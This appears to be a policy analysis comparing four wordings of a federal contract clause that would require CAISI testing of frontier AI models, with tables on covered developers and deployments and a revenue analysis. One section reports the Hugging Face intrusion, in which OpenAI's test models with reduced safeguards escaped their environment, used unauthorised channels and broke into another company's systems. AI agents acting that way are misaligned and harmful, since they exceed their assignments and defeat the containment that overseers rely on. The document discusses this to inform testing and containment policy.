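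xAI's cells don't depend on its 42-cent OneGov offer, which ends in March 2027. The company put a product called Grok for Government on GSA's schedule in July 2025, as TRT World's *Pentagon awards $200M AI contracts to Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk’s xAI* reported, so agencies could buy Grok there before OneGov offered it. And since xAI is now part of SpaceX, C would also put SpaceX's rocket launches for NASA and the military at risk. That is much more money than Grok brings in. It is also a threat that officials would hate to carry out, since they need the rockets.

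Microsoft's coverage under A and B is doubtful because much of what it sells agencies runs on OpenAI's models. A test of Copilot would largely be a test of GPT, and under B the duty would pass through Microsoft to OpenAI. Microsoft would have to submit one of its own models to CAISI only where the product ran on that model. Coverage is also uncertain because a seller could call an assistant bundled with an office suite incidental.

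Amazon's position is similar. FedScoop noted in 2025 that agencies have used OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through the Microsoft and Amazon clouds since before OpenAI and Anthropic had their own federal security approval. A contract for cloud services may not count as a contract for a language model. But Amazon also makes models, and IT Brew's *The federal government keeps making AI partnerships. Now what?* (2026) lists it, along with Microsoft, among the companies whose models GSA offers on USAi. If GSA pays for those models under a contract that meets the clause's test, A and B would both reach Amazon.

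Whether C and D would reach the two companies depends only on whether they develop frontier models. Microsoft has agreed to let CAISI evaluate its models, which suggests that it does. Amazon would very likely exceed Carson's threshold of $100 million a year spent on training computation, though a definition based on what models can do might leave it out.

A and B would not reach Meta, because agencies can use Llama without buying anything from the company. It is doubtful that C would, because that depends on whether Meta receives any federal award. Agencies advertise on Facebook and Instagram, including for recruitment, often through advertising firms. C would cover every frontier model Meta releases if the drafters counted a company that sells advertising space to a federal contractor as a supplier, but none if they counted only suppliers of technology.

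Mistral is a French developer that publishes some of its models and sells others, including through American cloud services. No federal purchase of its models is publicly known, but an agency with a cloud account could start using one without a new contract. Under A, CAISI could then test the product if the cloud contract counted. Under B, the cloud company would have to ask Mistral for access, and if Mistral refused, the cloud company could drop the model from its government catalogue. Under C, supplying a single model through another company's award would bring all of Mistral's frontier models into scope, so Mistral would probably tell its cloud partners not to sell its models to federal agencies.

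Until July 2026, Alibaba was clearly outside the reach of C. The Defense Department keeps a list, known as the 1260H list, of companies it regards as Chinese military companies, and its purchasing rules treat them as prohibited sources. That month, the Department of Defense's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026) instructed contracting officers not to treat Alibaba as a prohibited source on the basis of its listing. The listing alone therefore no longer bars Alibaba from defence contracts, and in principle it could receive one and fall under C. However, it doesn't appear to hold one, and a Chinese company seems unlikely to give the U.S. Commerce Department an unreleased model to win one.

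DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, publishes its weights, and nothing suggests that it sells to the government. A contractor could still build a product on those weights, since GSA dropped its proposed ban on foreign AI. Wording A would let CAISI test such a product, but CAISI could learn nearly everything the test would show by downloading the model.

Five of the ten developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft) already give CAISI access under voluntary agreements, and a contract condition would reach these five most easily. A condition could add Amazon, which C would probably reach, and perhaps Meta and Mistral. A and B would add almost no developers.

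None of the four wordings would reach a developer with no federal business. Such a developer might be a foreign laboratory, a new American company with rich investors and no interest in government customers, or an established developer that decided federal sales weren't worth the trouble. Third Way, a Washington think tank, argues for mandatory vetting of the most powerful models, whoever buys them, and would bar models that fail from the market. It objects that voluntary review isn't durable, even though most laboratories now cooperate. A contract condition is more durable, but only for companies that want federal contracts.

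### The deployments

For a developer that does hold federal awards, such as OpenAI, the second table shows which uses of its models CAISI could examine before they begin.

| Deployment | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency chat service bought through GSA | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agency's own tool, built on a model in the cloud | Doubtful | Doubtful | Yes | Yes |
| Chatbots on GenAI.mil | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
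| Model altered for military use on a classified network | No | Yes | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Small, weak model that answers questions about parking permits | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Consultant's own use of a chatbot on government work | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Consumer app and sales to businesses | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Publication of a frontier model's weights | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Developer's research with an unreleased model | No | No | No | Yes |
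| Developer's own hacking tests of a new model | No | No | No | Doubtful |

Wordings A and B apply to what the government buys, while C and D apply to the developer's strongest models wherever they are used. The four are therefore not successively broader, since A and B would cover a weak chatbot that C and D would not. A government that wanted agencies to buy reliable software and also worried about dangerous models reaching the public would need one wording from each pair.

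Forms A and B would not reach a chatbot that a consultant uses internally, because they would keep the GSA clause's exclusion for a contractor's internal tools. Under C, CAISI would have received the model behind the chatbot before its release to anyone, including the consultant, so nobody would need to know which tools the firm uses.

For the tool in the cloud, it is again unclear under A and B whether an ordinary cloud contract meets the test for a language-model purchase. The drafters could settle this by naming cloud services that include language models.

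C usually covers more models than B, but B could cover military versions that C misses. Suppose OpenAI released a model in March, after CAISI had tested it, and in July gave the Defense Department a copy that had been trained further on military data and refused fewer requests. B would cover the July copy because the department is receiving a new model. Under C, OpenAI could argue that the copy is the same frontier model CAISI tested in March. Drafters could prevent this by counting any further training or change of safeguards as a new release, but then thousands of minor updates to consumer products would count too. It would be easier to use B for the military version and C for the original.

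Whether D covers a developer's own hacking tests depends on what "use" means, and the Hugging Face intrusion makes that question very practical.

### GPT-6 Astra under each wording

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, four weeks before its new OneGov agreement took effect on 1 October.

Under A, CAISI would have needed 30 days with the product before agency staff could use it. If OpenAI had given the testers accounts on the day of release, the 30 days would have ended on 3 October, and agencies would have waited two days longer than they did. The public would have had Astra throughout that period. OpenAI could hardly object to such a condition, and CAISI would learn little from it that it couldn't learn by buying a subscription.

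B would have left the dates unchanged for civilian agencies. It would have improved the access, because OpenAI itself would have owed it, even on orders through a reseller, and CAISI could have asked for a version with fewer safeguards. If the Defense Department had wanted Astra before its public release, B would also have moved the test earlier to match. This earlier testing could build on the 2025 defence agreements. According to the passages that The Intercept published, the companies can help the department understand risks from "subsequent near-term frontier AI models or features". At present that means the developer provides information about upcoming models, and B would add access to the models themselves.

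Wording C would have required OpenAI to give CAISI access by 4 August, 30 days before the first release. It is the first wording under which a finding could have changed what the public received. OpenAI may well have given CAISI early access anyway under its voluntary agreement, but outsiders can't check whether it did.

Under D, the deadline would fall before OpenAI's staff first used Astra, and only OpenAI knows when that was. Anyone can check a public release against the contract, but the first internal use happens on the company's own servers, and staff may try out many half-finished versions of a model during training. To enforce D, the government would need the company's records or an inspector inside the company.

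### The models behind the Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 it reported that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into its infrastructure. The agents used a malicious dataset to exploit two weaknesses in how the site processes data, gained wider permissions and moved through the company's internal systems, taking tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. Hugging Face didn't know whose model the agents used. On 21 July, Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported OpenAI's explanation that the breach happened while it was testing its models' hacking skills with their safeguards deliberately reduced. OpenAI said the models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had already released, and "an even more capable pre-release model".

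The term "pre-release" matters for C. A week later, OpenAI (2026) said the stronger model was an internal research prototype that it had never intended to release. It said it had since deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted researchers' access to it. In the summary of its technical report, OpenAI attributed the incident primarily to this prototype, which it described as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. The models had communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited flaws in shared infrastructure and reached the internet, none of which their assignments required.

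| Wording | GPT-5.6 Sol | The internal prototype |
|---|---|---|
| A | Covered if an agency bought it, as a product with its safeguards on | Not covered |
| B | Covered if an agency or the military used it | Not covered |
| C | Covered before its release | Not covered, since OpenAI planned no release |
| D | Covered before internal use | Covered, unless testing doesn't count as use |

A and B depend on a sale, so they would not reach the prototype, which nobody was selling. C depends on a release, so a developer could keep its most capable model out of testing by not releasing it. The existing voluntary arrangements don't clearly fill that gap, because they too are tied to a release.

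D's wording would cover the prototype, but the intrusion happened while OpenAI was evaluating its models, so a drafter has to decide whether an evaluation counts as use. If it does, OpenAI couldn't run its own hacking test until CAISI had had the model for 30 days. CAISI would have to test first, probably with reduced safeguards, and its testers would face the same danger that surprised OpenAI, with a model whose developer didn't yet know what it could do. If evaluations don't count, OpenAI could have run the test that went wrong on the day it did, without telling anyone.

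Sharing the test would be better than either. OpenAI could give CAISI access when its own evaluation begins, so that both could test the model at the same time. That would have told the government about the prototype in July. It might not have stopped the break-in, because the failure was in keeping the models inside the test environment. OpenAI was testing its models because it already suspected they were good at hacking, and a government finding that the prototype was a strong hacker would have confirmed that. To stop the agents, someone would have had to inspect the test environment, and none of the four wordings requires that.

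A statute would be more direct, because it could impose containment rules on every developer, with or without federal customers. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, pushed to add such rules to the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). In a letter written two months before the intrusion, Carson had already called checks before release "necessary but insufficient", citing unauthorised access to Mythos. Carson asked for a duty to report incidents, including those involving unreleased models.

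After these break-ins, Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute scientist who objected to developers assessing their own products, also questioned whether companies whose models had escaped their tests were fit to help the Defense Department build guardrails. Her doubt supports outside testing, but outside testers would need to contain models better than the laboratories did, and CAISI has a much smaller budget than the laboratories.

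### How much money is at stake

A contract condition works only if the contract is worth keeping. The Defense Department's 2025 awards each had a ceiling of $200 million over two years, so a developer could earn at most $100 million a year on average. That was about 1.1% of Anthropic's annualised revenue at the end of 2025, which was about $9 billion. (Annualised revenue is what a company would earn in a year at its current pace of sales.) In August 2026 Reuters reported, citing a single source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July, which would make $100 million about 0.15% of it.

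Even that comparison overstates the money involved, because the department initially committed only about $2 million to each company. At its July revenue pace, Anthropic would take in that much in about sixteen minutes.

Public records don't allow a reliable total of what each developer receives from the government. When an agency buys ChatGPT through a reseller or Claude through a cloud account, the payment goes to the reseller or the cloud company. Direct awards can also be hard to find. Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* reports that OpenAI's largest public payout from the federal government in early 2026 was the $3.5 million for training at Cyber Command, and that seeing the record required logging in to a government contracting site. Together with the $2 million from the prototype award, that makes $5.5 million in known commitments.

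The government as a whole spends far more on AI. Brookings, a research institute, put federal AI obligations at $355 million in 2024 and $7.2 billion in 2026. It gives the increase as 966%, but its own figures imply about 1,900%, so they need some care. They cover all types of suppliers and aren't broken down by developer. OpenAI's known $5.5 million would be less than a tenth of 1% of the 2026 total. Brookings also counts $91.8 billion in potential awards, nearly all from the Defense Department, which is about thirteen times what agencies have obligated. The gap between award ceilings and committed spending evidently extends beyond the four developers.

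Some technology companies do depend on government contracts. Palantir earned $2.4 billion from them in 2025, about 53.7% of its revenue, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI and Palantir*, an analysis by the consultancy TBR. Palantir could hardly refuse a testing condition, but the language models in its products come largely from other companies, so it has few frontier models of its own to submit, if any.

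The 2025 figures strongly support the sceptic's case. A company with tens of billions in revenue would not rearrange its releases to protect a few million dollars, or even a hundred million.

The new usage pricing weakens that case somewhat. Anthropic's savings forecast implies that governments will pay it about $1.5 billion under the new OneGov terms. If the forecast covers the whole agreement, roughly 27 months, that is about $670 million a year, or 1% of Anthropic's July run rate. Some of it would come from state and local governments, but it is still several times the most the defence award could have paid, and it could grow with use.

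Developers also have reasons besides revenue to want federal customers. All four defence agreements have an information-sharing provision that, according to The Intercept, creates a two-way exchange. In announcing the awards, the Defense Department said they would help the companies to understand national security needs. A laboratory that knows what the military is worried about can build products that meet its needs, and can argue more persuasively about rules that affect the rest of its business. The companies also seek influence through lobbying. In the first quarter of 2026 Anthropic spent $1.6 million on lobbying and OpenAI $1 million, both company records, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). Anthropic spent nearly as much that quarter as the Defense Department had initially committed to the company for two years.

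Reputation is harder to measure. A hospital or a bank may trust a model more because federal agencies use it on sensitive data, and millions of federal employees who learn to work with ChatGPT or Claude may ask for it in their next job. But a developer could get most of these benefits by being a generally cooperative supplier. The benefits help explain why companies volunteer for testing, but they are a weaker reason to accept a binding duty the companies dislike. Anthropic's refusal to drop its limits on military use shows that at least one developer will risk federal business over terms it cares about.

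Whether the contract money outweighs the condition's cost to a developer depends on whether testing can run in parallel with the developer's own checks. A company with Anthropic's July run rate brings in about $5.4 billion a month. If a new model would raise its sales by 5%, and 30 days of access delayed the launch by a month, the company would lose about $270 million, more than the defence award could pay in two and a half years. If CAISI tested the model while the company finished its own checks, the launch wouldn't move and the company would spend only a few engineers' time.

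Wordings A and B require so little of developers that modest federal sales should be enough to get them to accept either one. OpenAI would have given up very little with Astra under A, and B would mostly require the kind of access that five of the developers already grant CAISI.

C requires more, but refusing it would also put more at risk, because it covers all federal awards. For Amazon, Google and Microsoft, these include large cloud contracts. Amazon announced a $50 billion investment in data centres for its government cloud customers in November 2025, according to IT Brew, and would be reluctant to give up those customers to keep a model from CAISI. OpenAI and Anthropic have no such cloud business with the government, so they would risk AI sales worth perhaps 1% of revenue, plus access and reputation. That is probably enough to make them comply if testing doesn't delay releases, since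 both companies already submit models voluntarily.

An all-awards threat also gives officials a lot of power, and the Anthropic dispute gives developers reason to fear that power. Carson's letter suggested recusal rules, under which reviewers would step aside while their agency was suing a developer or in a contract dispute with it. A developer might reasonably insist on such rules before agreeing to C.

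D is the hardest condition to buy with a federal contract. A leading laboratory uses its unreleased models to write code, run experiments and build the next model, so a 30-day wait before each internal use could slow the work its future revenue depends on. It would accept losing 1% of sales to avoid that. A company like Amazon, which has many other federal contracts to protect, might still accept D, as might a developer that had already decided to let inspectors in.
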